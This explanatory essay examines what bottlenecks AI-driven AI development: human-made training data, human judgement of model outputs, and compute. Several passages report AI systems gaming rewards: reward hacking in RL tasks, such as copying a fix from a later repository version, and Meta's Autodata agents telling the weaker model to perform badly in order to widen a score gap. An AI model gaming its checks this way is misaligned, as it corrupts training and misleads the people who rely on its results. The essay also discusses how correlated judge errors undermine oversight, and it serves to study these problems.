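# What limits AI-driven AI development: human data, human judgement of training outputs, and compute for tuning

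## What work goes into improving a model, and when is a step a bottleneck?

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of improving AI models. It includes gathering data, devising algorithms, running experiments, and training and evaluating models. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) divide most of this work between two jobs in *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, try to explain unexpected results and allocate computing power. Research engineers write code, keep experiments from crashing, fix bugs and assemble datasets. A few years ago, people did nearly all of this themselves.

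That has changed quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) attributes more than 80% of the company's newly merged code to its Claude models. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that by August, Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D on the company's own index, meaning that it completed most of a task from a broad request while a person supervised. It did not work fully on its own in any area the index covers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that agents, which are models that run code and use tools over many steps, finished 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. These are the developers' own measurements, and Anthropic concedes that counting lines of code overstates the gain. Even if the figures are accurate, how much faster models improve depends heavily on the steps that are still slow.

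### One turn of the cycle

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text by training on very large amounts of it, and each wrong prediction shifts the parameters slightly. Post-training then shapes the model with worked examples, people's preferences and reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, considers this two-part division too simple. Its *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty tasks under six headings, partly because a job like writing experiment code turns up in every phase of training. The two-part division is still good enough for following one improvement from start to finish.

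Suppose a developer's model is bad at finding mistakes in large spreadsheets. Somebody first has to notice this, perhaps from a low score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) or repeated complaints from users. If no benchmark covers spreadsheets and users don't spot the missed mistakes, the weakness can persist through several versions of the model.

Next the developer needs data. It can pay accountants to correct faulty spreadsheets and explain each correction, or have an existing model generate such examples. It can also build an RL environment, a task with a way of scoring attempts. Here that might be a spreadsheet with planted errors, tools for editing it, and a short program that counts the errors the model found. The count is a verifiable reward, a score from a mechanical check.

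No program can check whether the model explained a mistake clearly to the person who made it, so the developer collects preference data, which are records of which answer a person preferred out of several. A second model, the reward model, learns from these records to predict human judgements and then scores far more answers than people could read.

AI already helps to make this material. An employee of a frontier developer told the workshop that he had used internal tools to generate around a thousand RL environments, many more than he could have built himself. But OpenAI's agents succeeded at building training and evaluation environments in only 29% of cases, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the company's November figures. The two accounts are compatible, because someone who can easily recognise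 and discard the failures still ends up with many environments.

Researchers also have to choose hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training rather than learned during it. The learning rate, for example, sets how far each update moves the parameters, and the batch size sets how many examples the model processes between updates. Training can break down if the learning rate is too high, and it wastes time if the rate is too low. Theory seldom gives the best values, so researchers try several in proxy runs, which are small training runs used to predict what will work in a large one. These predictions can be wrong. One of the eight researchers interviewed for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) pointed to training methods that had never worked on small models but did work on large ones. The computing power used for these trials is called experiment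 compute, to distinguish it from the computing power used for the final training run or for serving users.

Once the settings are fixed, the developer launches the larger run, and a person or an AI agent monitors it. OpenAI's agents succeed without help 79% of the time at monitoring runs, but only 35% of the time at launching them.

Judging the outputs begins during training, when reward models and mechanical checks score every attempt. It continues afterwards with tests of whether the model finds errors in real spreadsheets and whether it has become worse at anything else. The model may also have learned to flag every cell as suspicious, which catches all the planted errors but is useless to an accountant. Models do much of this judging too. Toner and colleagues say that language models are routinely used to evaluate other models' output on a massive scale, in filtering training data, in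 safety training and in grading solutions.

Finally, somebody decides whether to keep the change, test it at a larger scale or drop it, and which weakness to work on next. People still make these decisions at OpenAI, according to the September instalment of its *Research acceleration* (2026). They set research priorities, choose which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

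Real teams run many such cycles at once, and the steps overlap. There is little documentation of how much time each step takes. Owen's interviewees said that forming hypotheses was vital but quick, and that coding and debugging took up most of their time. Those interviews took place before agents could work for hours unattended, so the proportions have surely shifted since.

### Three claims about what holds the cycle back

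Doubts about a rapid acceleration tend to settle on data, on judgement or on compute. Each doubt has a strong version.

Some argue that human data is a bottleneck because a model cannot generate good examples of a skill it lacks. Developers have already trained on most of what people have published. Models still lack knowledge that people use at work but never publish, such as how an auditor senses that a column of figures is wrong. Only people with the skill can supply this knowledge, and they do so at human speed, one field at a time, so more computing power or a better coding agent does not help.

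The claim that human judgement is a bottleneck starts from the fact that training strengthens whatever the judge rewards. A model makes some errors that it fails to detect when asked to check its work. A judge built from the same kind of model, on much the same data, will miss many of the same errors, so it will reward errors that training should remove. For now, a person has to catch them. As models produce more output, and output that is harder to judge, the supply of people able to judge it falls further behind.

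Tuning a new model takes compute because its best hyperparameters have to be found by trial, and each trial occupies expensive chips for hours or weeks, however fast its code was written. O'Shei (2026) argues in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* that a team that writes and debugs its experiments several times faster still has to wait for cluster time, so the pressure moves from labour to hardware. On this view, adding AI researchers without adding chips would mostly lengthen the queue for compute.

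### What counts as a bottleneck

A bottleneck is a step or input that limits the speed of the whole process no matter how much the other steps improve. A slow step need not be a bottleneck if the developer could shorten it by assigning more agents to it. If a step can't be sped up, it can turn out to be a bottleneck even if it looks quick today.

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, shows how low the cap sits. Let step *i* take a share *s*ᵢ of the original time, with all the shares adding up to 1, and let some improvement make that step *a*ᵢ times as fast. The step now takes *s*ᵢ/*a*ᵢ of the original total. Adding up the steps gives the new total time, and the speed-up is the old time divided by the new:

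speed-up = 1 / (*s*₁/*a*₁ + *s*₂/*a*₂ + … + *s*ₙ/*a*ₙ)

If half the time a process takes cannot be shortened, the process can at most double in speed, even if AI does the rest instantly.

The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another, but a team with several projects can work on one while another trains. It also assumes that the amount of work in each step is fixed, which matters more for the argument about compute. A researcher who chooses experiments better needs fewer of them, and so spends less time waiting even though each run takes as long as before. Economists account for such trade-offs with a model in which research labour and compute can partly replace each other.

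Some evidence fits the pattern that the law predicts. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used the company's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic's models, measured on a version of Epoch's index of benchmark scores, were improving at about 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). I would expect overall progress to speed up much less than people's own work if some steps had barely sped up, but I would not rely on this comparison.

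The twelvefold figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and developers are known to overestimate such gains. The 1.9 figure is an average over a year in which the tools kept improving.

### Why people still do a step

The fact that people still perform a step does not show that AI can't. People may still perform it for at least three different reasons, which those arguing about automation often confuse.

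Sometimes AI cannot do the work. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that the models had never seen. The agents' best efforts achieved 15% of the human method's gain, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. This early result is based on only one technique, but it fits METR's view of Anthropic, as summarized by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

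In other cases AI can do the work, but less well or at a higher price. Whether a 35% success rate at launching training runs is useful depends on how much a failed attempt wastes and how easily someone can detect the failure. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) notes that work agents appear to have finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct. The agents are not cheap either. OpenAI's median researcher used about $2,400 worth of them a day in October, at list prices. Steps like this slow the cycle but don't strictly cap it, and they slow it less as models become more reliable or cheaper.

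People also keep some steps for themselves by choice. A developer could let a model decide whether to release itself, and the model might decide well, but the company would be giving up control over a decision it has to answer for. This kind of limit remains even as models improve. A change of policy would remove it, and so might competition, which Toner and colleagues expect to push developers to automate as fast as they can.

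It can be hard to tell from outside why people still do a step. When Anthropic set Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, the agents designed every experiment, while people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. Anthropic says that Claude lags well behind people in choosing goals, which suggests people chose the problem because Claude would have done it less well. But a company might want people to choose safety problems even if a model could do it well. One useful test is whether the developer would hand the step to a model that did it better and for less money.

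### Bottlenecks move

Relieving one bottleneck tends to expose another. Once Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code, human review of that code became a new constraint. An automated reviewer now reads each proposed change, which takes some of the load off people. Anthropic estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai.

Scientists in other fields report something similar. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) discusses a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech that included a survey of 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. The researchers surveyed reported saving about seven hours a week with AI, but nearly half reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, so testing had not kept up with new ideas.

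New kinds of work can also appear as AI takes over existing tasks. In what Toner and colleagues call the "expanding pie" model, researchers find that further progress needs contributions that AI cannot yet make. If that is right, a calculation based on the share of time each task takes today will overstate the eventual speed-up. If AI instead learns each new task soon after it appears, the cap on the speed-up keeps rising and the calculation will understate it.

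METR saw no evidence at Anthropic of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress. Outsiders can check little of this, since METR states in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Fuller disclosure would not solve another problem, which Toner and colleagues had raised months earlier: when no bottleneck is visible, it is hard to know whether none exists or whether one has not yet started to slow progress.

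## Why are people still paid to produce training data?

People sell training data to AI developers in several forms. A demonstration records an expert doing a job, such as building a financial model step by step. A hard question with a checked answer lets a program mark an AI model's attempts. A rubric, a list of weighted criteria, serves the same purpose for answers with no single correct form. RL environments are the most elaborate, because the seller has to build both the tasks and the software in which the model attempts them.

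For Epoch AI's *Gradient Updates* newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and at startups that build environments. Their examples include a copy of Airbnb's website, where the model has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates, and an imitation Bloomberg terminal, where it works out companies' growth rates. Other environments use a real code repository at a point when some tests fail, and the model has to make them pass. One imitation spreadsheet program can support hundreds of tasks. Quality varies a lot, and a researcher at one developer complained of useless environments built around buggy copies of websites.

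### How a team makes one task

The work usually starts from something the current model gets wrong. *AutoDataBench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a process in which the data team agrees on acceptance criteria, runs the model on existing tasks and reads the records of what it did. For example, a model correcting invoices might find two documents that disagree about a price and use the price from the later one, without checking whether either document contains a statement that it replaces the other. Describing the weakness this way lets a writer build a different task around the same decision. "Made a reasoning error" would be too vague for that, and "got the March price wrong" would apply only to the original task.

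The writer then creates a new problem, perhaps with two delivery contracts instead of the price lists. The problem needs instructions, files for the model to work on and a program that checks the result. The team runs the current model on the draft problem several times to see how often it succeeds.

The best tasks are ones that the model solves sometimes. Common RL methods learn by comparing several attempts at the same task, so a task on which every attempt gets the same score teaches the model nothing. If the model succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is

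1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A model that solves a task 2% of the time has about a 15% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts, and about a 73% chance in 64. This helps explain why several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One person suggested retiring a task once the model solves it around 70% of the time.

If the model never succeeds, the task may be impossible. A second expert can check by attempting it without seeing the answer (a "blind solve"). Reviewers also look for reward hacking, where the model earns a high score without doing the work. In a coding task, for example, it might open a later version of the repository and copy the fix. One founder said making a task robust against such tricks takes many rounds of revision.

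People who run these projects find checking the work harder than recruiting experts. A founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts isn't that hard, but managing them and controlling quality is. A recurring worry is that contractors will submit a language model's work as their own, in which case the developer pays expert rates for data it could have generated itself.

### From crowd workers to bankers

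Early in the AI boom, data vendors such as Scale AI hired contractors in developing countries for fairly simple labelling. According to *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share*, most large vendors have since turned to skilled professionals. In *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*, Hornstein and Weinberg describe lawyers, doctors and people with PhDs grading models' answers.

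OpenAI's "Project Mercury" is an example of the newer work. El Chmouri (2025), in *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers’ workload*, reports that more than 100 former investment bankers were building financial models for OpenAI at $150 an hour, covering transactions such as restructurings and stock market listings. Applicants completed a 20-minute interview with a chatbot, a financial statements test and a modelling test. Contractors were expected to write a prompt in simple terms and build the matching model in Excel, following industry conventions, including for margins and italicised percentages. A reviewer sent back corrections before the work went into OpenAI's systems.

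Each contractor was expected to produce one model a week. At that pace, a hundred contractors would give OpenAI about 5,000 models a year, for one part of one profession. Extending this to every occupation would take many more contractors.

Total spending on training data is uncertain. *Feeding the machine*, a 2025 feature on the data industry, cites rough estimates from investors and insiders of more than $10 billion that year, most of it from about five companies. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on RL environments in the following year. Their interviewees mostly put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000. Even these sums are well below what developers spend on chips. OpenAI, for example, is projected to spend around $19 billion on research computing in 2026.

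Vendors have an interest in making their product sound indispensable, and high revenue does not prove that it is. Palazzolo, in *The Data Labeling Company Serving Chinese Model Builders*, judges data-labelling companies important but "not absolutely crucial", noting that their customers have sometimes cut spending. Developers may make such cuts without wanting less human data. A founder told Barber and Denain that developers were moving substantially more of the work in-house, where they avoid vendors' margins and can keep their training priorities secret.

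Mechanize makes a better argument for paying people well, although it is also a vendor. Its *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates what a developer spends on running a task after buying it. With 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each (a token is a short piece of text) at $15 per million tokens, one training run costs $480 per task, and five runs cost $2,400. If the task cost $1,000, getting it for free would save less than a third of the combined bill, while a faulty task could waste all the computing. The total depends on Mechanize's assumptions about attempt length and reuse, but the reasoning holds whenever computing costs more than the task.

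### How much progress comes from data?

Human data matters more to the pace of AI development if data accounts for much of the progress so far. Forecasters often divide that progress into growth in computing power and "algorithmic progress", meaning whatever lets a developer reach the same ability with less training compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls "algorithmic progress" something of a misnomer, because better data also reduces the compute needed.

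Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that data explains a large fraction of algorithmic progress. He compares Alibaba's Qwen3 with Meta's older Llama 2, which has nearly the same architecture and training setup but performs far worse. Llama 2 was trained mostly on loosely filtered web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions that resemble the benchmarks. Millidge also points to the billions of dollars that developers spend on experts and environments. He admits that he is arguing from experience without detailed evidence, and proposes testing the claim by training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same amount of compute.

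*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment published on Dwarkesh Patel's site, comes close to that test. It paired model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years and scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest budget, the newest data let a model match the 2019 baseline's score with 12.0 times less compute, while the newest model recipe reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7.

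This supports Millidge's view that data is important, but gives little support to the idea that paid experts drove the gains. Most of the newer collections came from filtering the same web crawl in better ways, sometimes with a classifier trained to predict which text would help. The experiment did not test expert-written or synthetic data. AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has pointed out that automated researchers could find many such improvements by trial and error, so progress in data could speed up along with the rest of AI R&D.

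The models were also tiny by current standards, and some improvements in model design help only at scale. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the past decade's efficiency gains in pre-training to innovations whose benefit grows with compute. An experiment on small models would miss much of that benefit. It may also overstate the value of careful filtering, since a large model can learn from mediocre text that would displace better material in a small one.

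Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open Tülu 3 models, writes in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* that developers routinely pay thousands to millions of dollars for new data that looks almost identical to popular benchmarks. He argues that this makes rapid gains on those benchmarks less surprising than they seem. He also thinks that data research relies on intuition that AI will struggle to automate. His example is a small set of synthetic instruction-following examples that unexpectedly improved Tülu 3's mathematics and reasoning. He considers this a lucky discovery that nobody could have made by steadily optimizing a score.

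The example is weaker than Lambert suggests. People noticed the benefit, but a model had generated the data. Agents that tried many small datasets and measured the effect of each on everything else might also notice such surprises more often than people do. A commenter on Lambert's essay objected more broadly that the forecast Lambert was criticizing already assumes AI researchers good enough to do messy data work. The two therefore disagree mostly about how soon AI will reach that level.

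### Which data is scarce?

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of data shortage. A quantity shortage means that a developer needs more data of the kind it already has, such as more coding tasks at the same difficulty. A quality shortage means that the existing data teaches the right skills at too low a standard. A coverage shortage means that the data doesn't teach a skill at all. For instance, a developer might have thousands of finished financial models but no record of how anyone built one.

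Paying people to produce data affects shortages of quantity, quality and coverage differently. Hiring experts to write additional routine coding problems is an expensive way to increase quantity when software can produce similar ones. An expert can raise quality by demonstrating good work, but only up to the expert's own standard. People may be the only source of data that fills gaps in coverage, because many working habits are never written down.

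The "human-quality ceiling" is Forethought's term for the best data that developers can readily obtain from human skill or human-made products. Below it, developers can improve their data by filtering out poor examples, recording experts or turning existing software into practice tasks. These methods all rely on skill that people already have, so they can't raise data quality above the ceiling. To go higher, an AI would have to construct better examples than any in its training data, perhaps by using far more time and computing power on each one.

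Human skill limits demonstrations more than it limits RL tasks. A banker who demonstrates how to build a financial model can, at best, teach an AI to build it as a banker would. But someone who writes a task with a reliable check can reward solutions they couldn't have found themselves, because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. Forethought notes that experts already build environments that yield better data than people could demonstrate. If better human examples ran out, further improvement would therefore be harder but still possible.

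Coverage can also get worse as AI research advances. Today's models understand current methods partly because people have described those methods in many tutorials, forum posts and code repositories. If an AI invents a new training method, no such material will exist, and a few machine-written papers would be a poor substitute. Forethought expects that AI would have to generate a broad set of examples to teach the method to its successors. Hiring more people would help little, because they would have no experience with the method either.

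### How far agents can produce the data

For several years, models have written training examples for other models. In Self-Instruct, an early method, a model expanded a small set of human-written instructions into a much larger one. Later systems assemble tasks that a program can check, or mine them from code repositories. In Absolute Zero, one model writes its own problems and is rewarded both for solving them and for proposing ones that help it learn. These methods produce many examples at low cost, but a model asked for hard questions often writes easy ones.

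Meta's Autodata tackles this by testing each question before accepting it. *Autodata* (Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which a "challenger" model reads a computer science paper and writes a question with a rubric. A small model and a model about a hundred times its size each attempt the question three times, and another model marks the answers. The system keeps the question only if the large model averages at least 65%, the small one scores below 50%, and the gap is at least 20 points. Otherwise the challenger receives feedback on what went wrong and tries a different angle.

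Accepted questions took an average of 6.6 rounds. The question was too easy in 80% of the failed rounds. The system produced 2,800 questions from more than 10,000 papers, and 1,300 of them passed a final quality check.

For legal questions the problem was the reverse. A single prompt produced questions so hard that the small model often scored zero on nearly every attempt, which left training with little to compare. Kulikov and colleagues therefore let a judging model decide whether each question suited RL, with no fixed thresholds. They then trained copies of the small model on questions from a single prompt or from the full loop, using equal numbers of each:

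| Further training of the small model | Computer science, harder test | Law, PRBench-Legal |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0.366 | 0.280 |
| Questions from a single prompt | 0.500 | 0.377 |
| Questions from the Autodata loop | 0.632 | 0.441 |

The small model overtook the large one, which scored 0.404 on the legal test without further training. This is good evidence that testing and revising questions makes them more useful. Gains were much smaller on a mathematics and physics benchmark, where the loop's questions added about one percentage point and single-prompt questions added about 0.7.

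It is less clear that the method would work for a developer's best model. These experiments used a far larger model to confirm that each question was solvable, and a frontier developer has no such model. Kulikov and colleagues suggest giving the same model more time or hidden information so that it can take the larger model's place, but they did not test this in their training experiments.

Meta's *Autodata* page from April 2026 also describes agents that cheated. They tried to widen the gap between the two models by telling the small model in its prompt to be weak. Other questions the agents wrote depended too heavily on particular numbers in a paper, so they tested little that would carry over to another problem.

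### Agents in the data team's job

Luo and colleagues tested whether an agent could take over the data team's work on a single task. They gave each of five agents an existing task and a record of another model's six attempts at it. The agent then had 45 minutes to write a new task that exposed the same weaknesses. They used 24 existing tasks covering software, science and business, and gave each agent two tries at each.

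A task's score was the product of three terms:

score = gate × difficulty × quality

The gate was 0 if the task had a disqualifying defect, such as a checker that accepted wrong answers or a problem that only changed the names in the original. Difficulty was 1 if the target model solved the new task between one and four times out of six, and 0 otherwise. Quality measured how many of the recorded weaknesses the new task brought out, with full marks for about 60% of them, because asking for all of them would have encouraged copying.

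No agent scored above 0.20 on average, and each produced only 5 to 10 usable tasks in 48 tries. The agents were good at aiming tasks at the right weaknesses, but at least three-quarters of their tasks were too easy or too hard. DeepSeek's model hit the difficulty range most often, but more than half of those tasks failed the gate, and staying too close to the original task is an easy way to match its difficulty.

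When the researchers gave the best agent three hours instead of 45 minutes, its score rose from 0.184 to 0.541, while the cost of a usable task barely changed, at about $12. An agent can learn how hard its task is only by running the target model on it and adjusting, and 45 minutes left little time for that. If results like these hold elsewhere, a developer could get more tasks by paying for more agent time, so writing this kind of task would not be a strict bottleneck.

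The $12 and the hundreds of dollars that developers pay for tasks made by people cover different work. The agents started with a finished task, a fixed format and a record of failures, and the $12 leaves out the target model's runs and the final judging. Luo and colleagues also never trained a model on the results, so they could not show that training on tasks aimed at a weakness would fix it.

### Is synthetic data a full substitute?

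Forethought says that purely synthetic data often does worse than mixtures that keep some human data, but gives no figures. The Autodata results don't test this claim, because every group trained on machine-written questions. The largest training set in the science experiment, twice the size of the others, combined two synthetic sources and did slightly worse overall than the loop's questions alone. The missing experiment would train identical models on equal amounts of synthetic, human and mixed data, then test them on work that resembled none of the three.

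Autodata also relied on human input, because it made its questions from research papers and court documents. Turning knowledge that people have already written down into exercises saves a great deal of labour in law or computer science, but it would help much less with skills that nobody has written down.

### What people still have to supply

The case for human data is therefore strongest for undocumented skills. Much of this knowledge is held by companies that have little reason to share their records with AI developers, though developers can get some of it by hiring former employees. Better agents could reduce the number of examples needed to learn such a skill. Collecting the examples also need not take decades. Forethought estimates that if 1,000 people in the same job recorded their work for four months, AI would gain about 300 years of experience in that job. Recording on that scale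 would require far more cooperation than developers get today.

People also have an advantage where no program can tell good work from bad. For example, an experienced lawyer writing a rubric has to decide which omissions matter, while a model that has misunderstood the subject may put the same mistake into both the question and the rubric. This advantage may not last, since models' judgement may improve. In coding, where tests can catch many mistakes, the choice to pay people to write routine tasks already seems to depend more on cost and reliability than on whether people are needed.

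Developers keep some of the human involvement by choice, as they do with release decisions. Meta thinks removing people completely is unlikely to be desirable, given how much training data affects a model's safety as well as its abilities.

Training data is easier for AI developers to collect for AI research than for most professions, because they employ the relevant experts and can observe their work without negotiating with another company. Code is plentiful, but records of good research judgement, such as why someone abandoned a promising experiment, are much rarer. Forethought suggests that developers may need to record researchers' screens or build environments for many parts of the job. A shortage of accountants' data could make a model less useful to accountants while doing little to slow the automation of AI R&D.

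## Can a model find its own blind spots?

Developers have reason to keep paying people for data because some skills have never been written down. Even if every skill were written down, they would still have a reason, because models have blind spots. These are kinds of error that a model makes and does not detect when asked to check its work. A model that cannot detect an error is poorly suited to writing the training data that would remove it.

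Suppose a bookkeeping model treats customers' deposits as income, though they are a debt until the company delivers the goods. The model writes practice problems with this mistake in the answer key, then gives full marks to answers that repeat it. Training on those problems would strengthen the mistake.

The argument for keeping people in data work generalises from cases like this:

1. A model that writes its own tests draws them from what it already represents, so it seldom tests for a problem it has no notion of.
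2. A model that marks its own answers tends to repeat the error that produced them.
3. Training reliably removes an error only if some test brings the error out and the marking penalises it.
4. Only people can supply the tests and marks that the model lacks.

Step 3 is close to a description of how training works, although training on something related may sometimes fix an error by accident. The other steps are claims about what models can do, and the evidence for them is mixed.

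### How well models check themselves

*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compares how often models correct an error in their own output with how often they correct the same error when it appears to come from elsewhere. Models did much worse on their own output, with an average shortfall of 64.5% on the benchmark's measure. This result supports step 2, but it also shows that the models had the information needed to find many of these errors. Adding a word such as "But" or "However" after a mistake prompted some models to correct it.

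How a developer prompts for a check also matters. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), a set of specialised prompts, each asking for one narrow kind of check, brought smaller models close to the accuracy of frontier models in several cases. The smaller models had struggled more with choosing the right way to check each proof than with the mathematics itself.

Better prompts would not help the bookkeeping model if it has learned the wrong rule. A survey of earlier research, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), concluded that self-correction works in tasks where reliable feedback is available from outside the model, such as a compiler's error message.

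### When two checkers miss the same errors

A developer could add a second model as a checker. How much this helps depends on whether the two models miss the same errors:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

If two checkers each miss 10% of errors and their misses are independent, 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of errors get past both. If the second checker instead misses 60% of the errors the first missed, 0.10 × 0.60 = 6% get past both. The second checker is still worth having, but a developer who assumed independence would expect only a sixth of the errors that actually get through.

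Real models share errors to a considerable degree. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On the other, with 349 models and 12,032 questions that mostly had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. (The 60% here counts only questions that both models got wrong, so it is a different quantity from the 60% in the invented example.)

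Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. They also used each model as a judge, marking other models' answers against its own. Each judge overrated weaker models because it accepted the wrong answers it shared with them. It underrated stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. Such a judge would be a poor guide for training a model to surpass it.

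Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar bias when judges read free-form answers. They first needed a measure of similarity that accounted for accuracy, since two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions anyway. Their measure compares the agreement they observed with the agreement they would expect from independent models of the same accuracy:

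similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A similarity score of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent ones would. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge 39 models' answers to 8,707 questions, without giving the judges an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct but only 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% to 41%).

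Goel and colleagues then compared 130 models from different developers, grouped by ability, and found that the more capable models made mistakes that were more alike. They measured similarity only on multiple-choice tests and did not establish why it rises with ability.

Newer evidence comes from current frontier models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to pick the better of two responses and compared their choices with reference labels. They also calculated how many fully independent judges would provide as much statistical information as each group. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, that number is *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*). These are their results on 400 pairs of responses:

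| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier and five small open models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

If judges are each wrong 8% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, then when one is wrong, another is also wrong about 60% of the time (0.08 + 0.56 × 0.92). The invented example is therefore realistic for three of the strongest models from three different companies. Adding weaker models brought in more independent information, but the vote of the three frontier models alone was more accurate on this test. On a second test, of response safety, the mixed group did best.

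### How much of the overlap is real?

Some of the measured overlap may come from errors in the tests' reference labels. If 3% of the labels were wrong, three perfect judges would all appear to make the same mistakes on those pairs. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random label errors hardly changed the correlation among ten weaker judges. But those judges were wrong more than a third of the time, so a few bad labels would matter much less for them than for judges that are wrong 8% of the time.

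Models may also share errors on multiple-choice tests because they favour the same answer letter. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) traces the largest part of one pattern of shared failures to such preferences, and little of the pattern remained after the researchers rotated the options. But letter preferences cannot explain the result in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), where 15 small models estimated quantities instead of choosing letters. Their average errors on each question had a correlation of about 0.65.

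The case for people also depends on people making different errors from models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical among human forecasters. The comparison is imperfect because the human figures come from earlier research on other questions, and a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that a group of people offers more varied judgement than a group of models. It doesn't show how often a person would catch a particular model's mistake.

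### What disagreement and mechanical checks can catch

Asking a model the same question many times exposes mistakes it makes only sometimes, but does little to expose those it makes consistently. In the estimation study, the small models' answers varied at random around each model's own average, so averaging many samples would remove the variation and leave the shared error.

Other models are better at flagging a model's errors than the model itself. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* notes that agreement with two larger models flagged one small model's errors better than 100 of the small model's own samples did. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested reviewers on 30 pieces of code and writing that contained 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the model that had produced the work found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of those reviews with a different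 model's raised this to 56.7%.

This may simply be because the second model was a better reviewer, since the mixed pair did not significantly outperform two reviews by the strongest outside model. Song's preprint is also missing some records, including the raw output of the same-model reviews. And planted errors may differ from the mistakes a model makes unprompted, which are the ones that matter here.

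Disagreement between models doesn't show which answer is right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote got only 84.3% right, less than the best single model's 90.5%. On questions that models got wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so the majority often outvoted a model that had answered correctly. A developer could send contested questions to a lawyer, or give the models the text of the law.

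Mechanical checks settle some of these questions without a judge. They also weaken step 1, because a search can run into a failure that nobody anticipated. A program can feed thousands of random inputs to code that a model wrote, and a crash will show up even if the model had no idea what might cause it. But the check has to be sensitive to the error. Checking that the accounts balance would not catch the bookkeeping model's mistake, because recording a deposit as income instead of debt leaves the two sides equal.

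### Anthropic's automated researchers

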